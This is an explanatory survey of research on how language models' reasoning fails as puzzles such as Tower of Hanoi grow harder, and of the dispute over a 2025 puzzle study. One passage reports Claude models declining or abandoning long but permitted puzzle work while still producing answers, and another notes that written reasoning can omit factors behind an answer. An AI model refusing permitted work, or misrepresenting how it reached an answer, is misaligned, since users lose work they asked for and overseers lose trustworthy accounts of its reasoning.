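# Mapping how language models reason as problems get harder, to find where the reasoning fails

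## What a reasoning trajectory is and why difficulty has to vary

A reasoning trajectory is the sequence of steps or internal states that a language model passes through in one attempt at a problem. Researchers collect trajectories on problems of varying difficulty and compare successful attempts with failed ones to find where the failures went wrong and what kind of mistake caused them. The remedy depends on both. For example, a model that loses its place in a long calculation needs a different remedy from one that never found the right method.

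### How a language model writes out its reasoning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and has the model compute probabilities for the next one. Because sampling is random, two attempts at the same problem usually differ, and one may succeed where the other fails.

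Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the candidate tokens and measured in bits. For the four probabilities above, H is about 1.75 bits, close to the 2 bits that four equally likely tokens would give. If the model had put 0.97 on "all" and 0.01 on each of the others, H would be 0.24 bits. High entropy means uncertainty about the next token, but not necessarily about the problem, since a correct step may have several equally good wordings.

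To compute these probabilities, the network produces a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Hidden states can carry information that never appears in the written text, so researchers train small classifiers called probes on them to predict properties such as whether the coming answer will be correct.

Chain-of-thought text is the reasoning a model writes before answering. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a lot of this text before it answers. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* gives its length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

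Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, warn against reading this text as a transcript of the computation. They cite earlier experiments in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers, or gave plausible reasons for conclusions they had reached some other way. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produces the answer, and researchers can't assume it is high. The text may still be useful evidence. If failing attempts repeat themselves more than successful ones do, that is a fact about the model's behaviour whether or not each sentence accurately describes what the network did.

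### Seven moves and one mistake

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the left peg, ordered from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to the right peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and places it on another, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need seven moves and ten disks need 1,023. The number of disks is the complexity level here, meaning the value of the parameter that makes a task harder without changing its rules.

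*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study of reasoning models on puzzles, includes a seven-move solution in its instructions to the models. The table compares that solution with an attempt in which the fourth move puts a disk on the wrong peg. Disk 1 is the smallest. Each position lists the left, middle and right pegs, with the disks on each peg listed from bottom to top.

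| Move | Correct attempt | Position after it | Faulty attempt | Position after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | disk 1, left to right | 3 2 / – / 1 | disk 1, left to right | 3 2 / – / 1 |
| 2 | disk 2, left to middle | 3 / 2 / 1 | disk 2, left to middle | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| 3 | disk 1, right to middle | 3 / 2 1 / – | disk 1, right to middle | 3 / 2 1 / – |
| 4 | disk 3, left to right | – / 2 1 / 3 | disk 3, left to middle (illegal) | 3 / 2 1 / – |
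| 5 | disk 1, middle to left | 1 / 2 / 3 | disk 1, middle to left | 3 1 / 2 / – |
| 6 | disk 2, middle to right | 1 / – / 3 2 | disk 2, middle to right | 3 1 / – / 2 |
| 7 | disk 1, left to right | – / – / 3 2 1 | disk 1, left to right | 3 / – / 2 1 |

The faulty fourth move would put disk 3 on top of disk 1. Suppose a checking program refuses it, leaves the disks where they are and carries on. Moves 5, 6 and 7 are then identical to those in the correct solution, and all of them are legal, but the attempt ends with the largest disk still on the left peg. The first error is the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the valid steps before it. Here that is move 4, although the damage only becomes obvious at the end. (If the program carried the illegal move out instead, disk 1 would lie underneath disk 3, and move 5 would be illegal too.)

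The trace is the reasoning text the model writes during this attempt. The trajectory can be the seven moves, or the sequence of entropies or hidden states along the way. A prefix is the trace up to some point, such as the end of move 3. A rollout is a new continuation that the researcher samples from a prefix, or from the problem statement alone, through to an answer. If nine of ten rollouts from the prefix ending at move 3 solve the puzzle, but only two of ten from the prefix ending at move 4 do, then move 4 greatly reduced the model's chance of success. In the two that still succeeded, the model evidently corrected the mistake.

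Such recoveries are common in reasoning models. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps traces as networks of linked statements, reports that most wrong steps never serve as a premise for the final answer. Among these unused errors, the model had switched to another strategy in 40% of cases and had checked and corrected the step in 33%. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds, by contrast, that a small open model's errors on competition mathematics often appear early and then spread through locally coherent steps. The two findings are compatible because the second study labels a segment invalid only if its error prevents a correct final answer, which excludes the harmless mistakes that make up most of the first study's count.

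In a puzzle, a step is a move, but in ordinary prose researchers have to decide where each step begins and ends. "The error is at step 12" means little without the rule used to divide the trace. Sourav and Balwani split traces into sentences. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* splits them at every blank line. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, also start from blank lines but merge the blocks until each has at least 400 tokens.

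### What a final score leaves out

Two models might each solve the three-disk puzzle in 15 of 25 attempts but fail for different reasons. The first model's failures resemble the one in the table. It has the right method but makes one mistake in carrying it out, which is an execution error. The second model begins its failed attempts by moving disk 1 to the middle peg. It then follows the standard pattern correctly, so the whole tower ends up on the middle peg instead of the target peg. This is a planning error, a failure to find the right method or sequence of steps. Every move is legal, so a program that checks only legality would not detect the error. The two models have the same score, but more careful bookkeeping would help only the first.

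Real models show gaps of this sort. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. One version had learned from final answers and the other by imitating human-written solutions. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, on 16.6% and 14.8% of problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of the first version's and 4.4% of the second's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters disagreed a good deal. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% or as high as 22.8%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to object.

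Wrong answers also come from different kinds of failure. Subhnil and colleagues took failed traces of Qwen3, an open model, on hard mathematics problems and sampled rollouts from successive prefixes. They count a trace as recoverable at a given point if rollouts from there, or from some later point in the trace, succeed more than 10% of the time. Some traces were unrecoverable from the problem statement onward, which they call a capability gap. Others stayed recoverable at every prefix tested but still ended in a wrong answer (a near miss). In the rest, one identifiable step made the trace unrecoverable. Capability gaps were the most common type at both model sizes tested, and fewer than half of the failed traces were recoverable at the outset. Grading only the final answer doesn't distinguish these cases, although trying again makes sense after a near miss and wastes computing time on a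 capability gap.

### Why one difficulty level is not enough

Comparing successful and failed attempts requires enough examples of both. Shojaee and colleagues sampled 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. If 24 of the 25 succeed, a researcher can't tell which features of the one failed trace are typical of failure and which are peculiar to that attempt. The same problem applies to the one success if 24 fail.

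Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 on 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. Each model attempted five instances of each puzzle per level, or 105 attempts per level. The open model Qwen3 235B solved 69.5% at the easiest level, 44.8% at the second, 21.0% at the third and none at the hardest. A researcher who had only the hardest level would have 105 failed Qwen3 traces and no successful ones to compare them with. GPT-5 fell from 83.8% at the easiest level to 5.7% at the hardest, where it solved six puzzles.

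A level that suits one model can also be useless for another. Sourav and Balwani gave five models Boolean satisfiability problems, in which the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true. Qwen3-14B stayed above 90% accuracy at every level they tried, while Llama3-8B dropped below 30% at the harder ones. So for each model, they kept only the levels where its accuracy was between 30% and 90%. This range is a mixed-success band, in which the model both succeeds and fails often enough for a comparison. The idea comes from the theory of human testing, where an item is most informative when success is neither certain nor impossible. Sourav and Balwani describe their cut-offs as ad hoc, and a study with more attempts per level could presumably use wider ones.

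Varying the difficulty level also shows how accuracy changes as the task grows, which researchers often want to know. Accuracy may decline gradually, or it may collapse, falling steeply to near zero over a narrow range of levels. Tests at a single level can't distinguish these patterns or show whether the position of the first error changes with difficulty.

### Three kinds of record and who can get them

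The written trace is the easiest record to use. Researchers can read the whole trace of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but companies that serve closed models often withhold it. OpenAI offers a summary of its hosted models' reasoning instead of the raw tokens. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full reasoning text of its open-weight model. Access to traces affects which models researchers study. Shojaee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models because they could read the thinking traces. Berdoz and colleagues report GPT-5's accuracy but analysed the structure of the reasoning only in open models.

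Reading token probabilities requires either a service that returns them or the model's weights. Microsoft listed token log-probabilities as unsupported in its hosted service for OpenAI's o3-generation reasoning models. Reading hidden states requires the weights and the hardware to run the model. Subhnil and colleagues, for example, read layers 23 and 24 of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The most detailed evidence therefore comes from small open models, and outsiders can study the strongest closed models mostly through their answers.

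### From graded steps to readable traces

Looking for the first error comes from studies where people graded solutions line by line. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, raters marked the first major mistake in each solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scaled this up to 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and deliberately used the labels only up to the first incorrect step.

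*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) strongly influenced the practice of varying difficulty. It treats a task as a graph of operations, in which each node is an intermediate value with arrows coming in from the values it depends on. To compute 7 × 49 by hand, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the carried 6 to get 34, and writes 34 before the 3 to get 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations, which gives a measure of difficulty that researchers can increase. On multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and an optimisation problem, the accuracy of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 scored 59% on three-digit by three-digit multiplication. Training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples made it almost perfect on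 the sizes it had seen, but it still failed on larger ones.

Dziri and colleagues also used the graph to sort errors into three types. A local error is a wrong operation on correct inputs, like move 4 in the table. A propagation error is a correct operation on inputs that are already wrong, like the positions after moves 5 to 7. A restoration error is a wrong operation that happens to give the right value. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign of memorised patterns, and argued more broadly that the models were matching fragments of computation from their training data.

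Their theoretical argument is that errors compound. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, and c an upper limit on the chance of getting from a wrong value back to the right one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c, and as n grows this upper bound approaches c/(c + ε) exponentially fast. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the limit is about 1%. The argument depends on c being much smaller than ε, which is a fair assumption for models that wrote each step once and moved on, but much less safe for a reasoning model that goes back and repairs its work. If c were also 0.01, the proof would no longer rule out 50% accuracy at any length, though such models might not reach it. How often they recover from errors would have to be measured.

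By 2025, outsiders could read the long traces of some reasoning models, and researchers could combine graded tasks with step-by-step checking. A natural first step is to choose complexity levels that cover both success and failure, and see how the model's accuracy changes across them. Researchers then look for the first error in each failed trace, and read each trace as a whole because some failures have no single bad step. If the weights are available, they can also look inside the network for signs that don't appear in the text. Finally, they test the cause by replacing the suspected step, sampling new rollouts, and checking whether the success rate changes.

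## The 2025 puzzle study and the dispute over it

Shojaee and colleagues carried out most of these steps in June 2025, using four puzzles and some of the strongest reasoning models then available. They found that accuracy collapses as the puzzles grow, and suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Later work has mostlyupheld the measured curves but not that suggestion, although some of the best-known objections to the study also contained errors.

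### Four puzzles that can grow

The study first compared models with and without thinking on mathematics benchmarks, but the results were ambiguous. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the two kinds of model did about equally well with the same token budget. The thinking models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and their lead was larger on the 2025 one. This may mean that thinking helps more on harder problems. It may also mean that the training data contained the older questions, since people scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam while models scored lower. The study therefore turned to puzzles.

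Tower of Hanoi was one of the four puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red checkers start on the left of a row and blue ones on the right, with one empty space between them. The two colours must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the task is to rebuild two stacks of blocks as one stack in a given order, using a third position as workspace. The table's last column shows roughly where reasoning models failed, which varied by model.

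| Puzzle | Complexity level | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | n checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | n actor–agent pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | about 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | n blocks | roughly proportional to n | by 30 blocks |

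Each puzzle had a simulator, a program that applied the proposed moves one at a time and checked each against the rules. It recorded the first illegal move and the type of mistake, then compared the final position with the goal. A solution longer than the minimum still counted as correct.

The main comparison was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network without the reasoning training. Each model made 25 attempts per level and could generate up to 64,000 tokens in each attempt.

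### Three regimes

On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. At middle sizes, the thinking models were clearly more accurate. Their accuracy collapsed later, as puzzle size increased, but at the largest sizes both kinds of model scored zero or close to it.

Thinking uses extra tokens, so comparing single attempts is unfair. The study therefore also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, at equal total token budgets. A model that answers directly can make many attempts with the tokens needed for one long trace. The extra attempts were enough for it to match the thinking model on MATH-500, but not on medium-sized puzzles.

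Part of this three-regime pattern would appear with almost any two models. If both solve nearly everything at the easy end and nothing at the hard end, their accuracy can differ much only at medium difficulty. Thinking also sometimes lowered accuracy on easy puzzles, which is less predictable.

More recent work suggests that the benefit of thinking depends on the type of task as well as its size. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with instruct models, which answer without a long trace, on six benchmarks. The thinking models were more accurate on four. On LogiQA2, which the paper classes as a pattern-matching task, the instruct models did better, at 58.4%. Both kinds reached 96–99% on LogiQA2 when no failure was detected in their reasoning, so the gap came from how often they recovered after a failure. On benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, the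 thinking models recovered two to three times as often as the instruct models.

### River Crossing without a solution

In the study's River Crossing puzzle, the boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. Six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat under the puzzle's rules. The first version of the study tested such instances anyway, and the simulator scored every answer to them as a failure.

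Two critiques pointed this out within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) lists Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as its first author and Alex Lawsen, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, as its second. Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluator METR wrote the other, an essay titled *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025).

The final version of the study drops the instances with six or more pairs. Those instances have no solution, but the appendix says only that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at that size because the boat would need to hold four. It also argues that the main finding stands because the models had already collapsed at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists. That is a fair reply for those models.

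It doesn't extend to reasoning models in general. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable instances, ten times each. The model had little trouble when the boat held two people, which is enough for at most three pairs. It also reliably solved instances with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three.

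The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. A boat for four can carry two whole pairs across and bring one pair back, again and again, and no actor is ever separated from their own agent. That makes 197 crossings of the same simple pattern. With a boat for three, the solver has to split pairs up and find one of the few safe orders. So the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty unless the boat stays the same size, and even then the puzzle may become impossible before it becomes long. (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues make a slip here too. Their discussion describes more than five pairs with a boat for three as having a broad range of solutions, although by their own criterion those instances have none.)

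### Whether the models ran out of room

The written solution to Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so at some size it can't fit in the output. Opus and Lawsen argued that this explained the collapse. In the first version of their comment, they estimated the tokens needed as 5(2ⁿ − 1)², assuming that a model writes out the whole sequence again at every move. From this they derived a maximum of seven or eight disks within 64,000 tokens, which is about where the collapse occurred.

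The estimate is wrong because the required answer lists each move once, so its length grows in proportion to the number of moves, not its square. The comment also miscalculates from its own formula, which gives about 80,600 tokens for seven disks. That exceeds the limit, yet the models solved more than half of the Hanoi instances that needed around 100 moves.

If each move instead takes ten tokens, eight disks need 2,550 tokens, ten disks 10,230, 12 disks about 41,000 and 13 disks about 82,000. The limit then falls between 12 and 13 disks, but the collapse begins near eight. A revised version of the comment uses the ten-token figure and concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

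The 64,000-token budget has to cover both the thinking and the answer, and the instructions told the models to write complete move lists while exploring. At 12 disks, one full draft and one final answer would already exceed the budget, so the limit could affect results at that size. At 13 or more, it makes success impossible. The final version of the study removes the towers above 12 disks. At eight disks, though, the budget has room for 25 complete lists, and the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 or 50 of 255, so running out of tokens can't explain the error.

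Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output explanation more directly by asking for the solution in stages. Each prompt gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks. In a second setup, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory of the moves. They did worse, with difficulties from four disks onward. In most of those trials, the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without reaching the goal.

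Asking for the solution in instalments avoids the long answer but may add a difficulty. A model that starts halfway through the puzzle has to work out which part of the standard solution comes next, whereas a model writing the whole list can continue a pattern. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, included the optimal strategy in every prompt and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini then had at most an 8% chance of error on any step, for towers of up to 12 disks. This weakens the case that the eight-disk failure shows a fixed limit on playing the puzzle one step at a time, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the model and the prompts both differed from those in the earlier replication.

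According to The Decoder, the comment by Opus and Lawsen was full of errors and Lawsen had meant it as a joke. Many readers nevertheless took it for a serious rebuttal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces a post in which Lawsen recalls hearing from a researcher that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. The comment's River Crossing objection is still correct, and Chan made it independently.

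### Why the traces get shorter

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models used more thinking tokens at first, then fewer as they neared the collapse point, although they were still well below the generation limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues found this counterintuitive and took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning effort scales with difficulty.

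Chan reran the Hanoi task and read the outputs. From nine disks upward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to complete by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, often declined to attempt ten disks. Chan argues that the shorter traces reflect good judgement about a tedious task. If so, the study measured a model's willingness to do the work as well as its ability.

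This explains much of the drop in Claude's token use at nine disks and above, but not the failures at seven and eight, where the collapse begins. It also fits poorly with the instalment experiment, in which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that tokens per request fell on towers beyond the model's range even when each request asked for only a few moves. A model trained to avoid long outputs might still respond to the size of the whole puzzle, so the explanation could be compatible with that result, but nobody has shown that the avoidance alone causes the drop.

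Shorter traces aren't a general sign of overload either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a character knows or believes. On the hardest of three benchmarks, the errors clustered among extremely long responses. The pattern was weaker on the second and weakest on the third. Falling token counts would not have revealed these failures.

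### Supplying the algorithm

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. To move n disks, the procedure moves n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target, and then the n − 1 disks on top of it. The researchers expected this to help, because finding a method should take more work than following one, but accuracy collapsed at roughly the same number of disks as before.

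The simplest explanation is that the models already had the method. Chan saw Claude write the correct algorithm without help, in the same outputs that ended in wrong moves. Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a Lua program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but admit that they ran too few trials for a sound statistical result. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs probably appear in the training data, so writing one doesn't demonstrate understanding. Even if the models memorised the method, they still had it, so these tests point to execution errors on Tower of Hanoi.

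The final version repeats the experiment on Checker Jumping to meet the objection that the Hanoi algorithm is too familiar. Again, supplying the algorithm didn't help. But this algorithm doesn't specify which move to make. It tries every slide and jump and backtracks at dead ends, so a model following it by hand still has to search. The result therefore doesn't show that models fail at Checker Jumping even when told which moves to make.

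Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini the actual optimal strategy for this puzzle and asked for one move per call. The model completed the puzzle in 14% of runs with 11 checkers of each colour (143 moves), but never with 12. Some of the failures came from a few steps that it got wrong more than half the time, while it made almost no errors on most other steps. Long solutions were therefore still difficult even with the strategy, but the difficulty appeared far beyond the 24 moves at which the models in the 2025 study had collapsed.

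### Reading candidate solutions in a trace

The study also examined the reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The instructions required the model to write complete move lists while thinking, so a program could find each candidate solution by searching for text such as "moves =". The program recorded each candidate's position as a fraction of the trace's length and kept only the first occurrence of any repeated list. The simulator then checked each candidate, and the researchers plotted correct and incorrect ones by position for each complexity level. For Tower of Hanoi, they also divided the traces into segments and computed the share of correct candidates in each.

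On the smallest towers, up to three or four disks, correct candidates tended to appear early, and accuracy fell or fluctuated in later segments of the trace. On larger towers, up to seven disks, accuracy improved slightly as the trace went on. With eight or more disks, it stayed close to zero throughout. The other puzzles showed a similar pattern. Correct candidates came before incorrect ones when the puzzle was easy, the order reversed at moderate difficulty, and no correct candidates appeared beyond the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed.

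Researchers call the pattern on easy puzzles overthinking, meaning that a model keeps reasoning at length after it has found the right answer. In a two-disk trace from the study, Claude finds the three-move solution at once and then goes over it six times. Much of the rechecking concerns what the model treats as a misprint in the goal description, so some of it has a purpose.

The plot for easy puzzles is harder to interpret because it leaves out duplicates, including those six repetitions of the same list of moves. Once a trace has the right answer, only a different list can add a new point, and most different lists are wrong. Some of the late decline in accuracy therefore comes from leaving out duplicates. The plot still shows that the model sometimes wrote down wrong alternatives after a correct solution, but not that it became less confident in that solution or that its final answer got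 worse.

If Claude stops working through the puzzle at nine disks and above, as Chan observed, a trace with no correct candidate may contain no serious attempt. Researchers can distinguish this from a long, unsuccessful search by reading the trace, but not from the method's results alone.

A River Crossing trace from the study shows that a list of candidates also leaves out mistaken rejections of correct moves. The puzzle has two pairs, and the study's instructions include a valid solution for that size as an example of the answer format. Claude considers sending actor 1 and agent 1 across and bringing agent 1 back, which is a correct start. It then rejects these moves because actor 2 would be with agent 1 in the absence of agent 2, although agent 2 is on the same bank. Later it returns to the same two moves and sends actor 2 and agent 2 across next. This leaves actor 1 with agent 2 while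 agent 1 is absent, but Claude concludes that no rule was broken. The simulator would place the first error at this third move. The earlier mistake, which made the model abandon a good start, appears only in the prose.

### Where the first wrong move falls

In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves, the first illegal move often came around move 100. With 12 disks, some attempts failed before move 50. In River Crossing with three pairs, the first illegal move came as early as move 4 of 11. Thinking models got further on average than their counterparts without thinking, but the point where they failed varied more. On puzzles hard enough that accuracy had collapsed, the models without thinking occasionally got further.

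The comparison between ten and 12 disks is more informative than the study suggests. The standard method for 12 disks starts by moving the top ten to the target peg, using exactly the moves that solve the ten-disk puzzle. A model that writes 100 correct moves at ten disks could write the same 100 at 12, so if it fails earlier at 12, the cause can't be harder moves at the start. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the earlier failure as inconsistency in how models apply a method at different sizes. The attempts at 12 disks may also have been among those in which Claude wrote an answer without working it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that small random slips cause the Hanoi collapse, and such slips would also make the point of failure vary.

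To rule out chance, the study ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next token. In Tower of Hanoi, the model then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with normal sampling it had solved 18.2% at eight and collapsed at nine. In Blocks World, it failed from four blocks onward at temperature zero, but with sampling it solved 44.1% at four and didn't collapse until 30. The study concludes that sampling isn't the main cause. But temperature zero produces essentially the same answer every time, so the 25 attempts at each level amount to one. A single failure at a level where sampled attempts succeed almost half the time is weak evidence of where the model collapses.

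The contrast between puzzles needs another explanation. Claude solved five-disk Hanoi (31 moves) almost perfectly but failed at an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models had little to learn from. Opus and Lawsen point out that River Crossing requires search, whereas Hanoi doesn't because a simple rule determines every move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that three pairs have a far smaller search space than eight disks. This doesn't answer the objection, because someone who knows the rule for Hanoi never has to search that space. Familiarity and search could both contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Both sides agree that the number of moves can't be used to rank different puzzles by difficulty.

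### The argument for a general ceiling

These results can all be explained without a general limit on reasoning. In their limitations section, Shojaee and colleagues call the puzzles a "narrow slice" of reasoning tasks, and they worded the version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, a little more cautiously than the first. In places, they changed "zero" accuracy to "near-zero", and the abstract now raises questions about the nature of the models' reasoning abilities instead of questioning their "true" abilities. They still describe the fall in thinking tokens as a fundamental limitation.

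Chan accepts, for the sake of argument, that language models can't carry out thousands of steps by hand without a mistake. People can't reliably write out 1,023 Hanoi moves either, and a sensible person would write a short program instead. Failing at manual execution is a real limitation, but a much narrower one than being unable to reason in general. Chan also counts the study among a series of arguments, dating back to the 1960s, for a fundamental limit of neural networks based on a toy problem. Later networks overcame several of those limits.

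In June 2025 the dispute was partly about what to expect. By the end of 2026 there was much stronger evidence, including the proof that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of the P versus NP problem for formulas made from additions and multiplications. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains it using two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On larger tables both add up many such products and differ only in the signs. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but none was known for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

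On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP found by an internal research version of Claude. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Claude wrote both, and Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. The two proofs share some ideas and differ at key points. In the same report, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur says the advance goes far beyond previous techniques. The report also mentions an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis from shortly before.

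These proofs are hard to reconcile with a ceiling that appears at eight disks or three actor–agent pairs. Models can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, so the study's favoured explanation for success at Tower of Hanoi doesn't work here. The models also come from the same two companies as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which collapsed on the puzzles 17 months earlier. If the newer models are different enough that the warning about "current approaches" doesn't apply to them, then further development removed the barrier, which is not what "fundamental" suggests.

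Another possible reply is that a proof checker is an external tool, and the study deliberately excluded tools. A checker can reject a faulty step and give the model another chance, so 73,000 valid lines don't show that a model can write long sequences unaided without a mistake. But a checker doesn't supply the idea for a proof. Open conjectures also fit the description in the study's appendix of problems where tools become valuable, which are those whose solution procedure is unknown and takes compositional reasoning to develop.

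The puzzle curves are still useful measurements of particular models under stated conditions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that a model from another company also failed at the Tower of Hanoi near eight disks. *A model of errors in transformers* reproduced the collapse after randomly relabelling the disks, which makes a memorised solution useless. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same design, with puzzles of adjustable size and explicit rules, to locate where collapse begins.

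The point at which reasoning fails depends on the procedure as well as the model. Pushkin and Abbé tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without external tools on Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each colour, a puzzle of 323 moves. The model never finished when it produced one move per call, but it succeeded in 80% of runs when it also predicted eight moves ahead at difficult points and a vote among overlapping predictions decided the next move.

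## Choosing the problems and the difficulty levels

Researchers have to choose the right problems and difficulty levels before they collect any traces. The arguments over unsolvable River Crossing instances and the 64,000-token limit were both about this choice.

### What a difficulty scale needs

Most studies of this kind use a generator, a program that produces new instances of a problem at a chosen size. The rules, the prompt and the answer format stay the same at every size, so a change in accuracy should come from the size alone.

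It helps if a single parameter sets the difficulty level, but many generators change several things at once. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 tasks for decision-making agents, increases grid size, the number of objects, randomness and task length together. Average success across four agents fell from 55% at the easiest level to 17% at the hardest, so the levels are in the right order, but the drop doesn't show which change caused it. *SPARK* (2026) similarly combines two factors in its logic problems, the length of the rule chain and the number of irrelevant facts, into one score from 0 to 1, so two problems with the same score may be hard for different reasons.

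Each instance also needs a proof that it has a solution. One way to provide this is to build the instance from a solution. *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generates a working Python program and blanks out some of its variables, constants and operators. The model must fill the blanks so that the program follows a prescribed path and returns a prescribed value. The original program meets both conditions, so each instance has at least one solution.

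For other puzzles, arithmetic shows whether an instance can be solved. In the water-jug puzzle, the player must measure an exact amount by filling, emptying and pouring between two jugs. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* gives the classical condition that the target must fit in the larger jug and be a multiple of the greatest common divisor of the two capacities. Jugs of 3 and 5 litres can therefore measure 4 litres, but jugs of 4 and 6 litres cannot measure 3, because every amount they can reach is even.

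The checking program should test an answer against the rules instead of comparing it with a stored solution. A toy puzzle in *Codoku* has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six are valid, and a comparison with the original program would reject five of those six. A checking program can also accept invalid answers. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, the published program for Checker Jumping tests whether a jump passes over an occupied cell, but not the colour of the piece there, so it would accept jumps over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid.

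Finally, the reasoning and the answer have to fit within the output limit. Researchers can estimate the length of the shortest answer in advance. Afterwards, they can check why each response ended and separate those that the limit cut off from those that finished but were wrong.

### Five ways to be harder

A problem may be harder only because its solution is longer. Even when two puzzles use the same parameter n, their solution lengths can grow at very different rates.

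| n | Tower of Hanoi, 2ⁿ − 1 moves | Checker Jumping, (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 35 |
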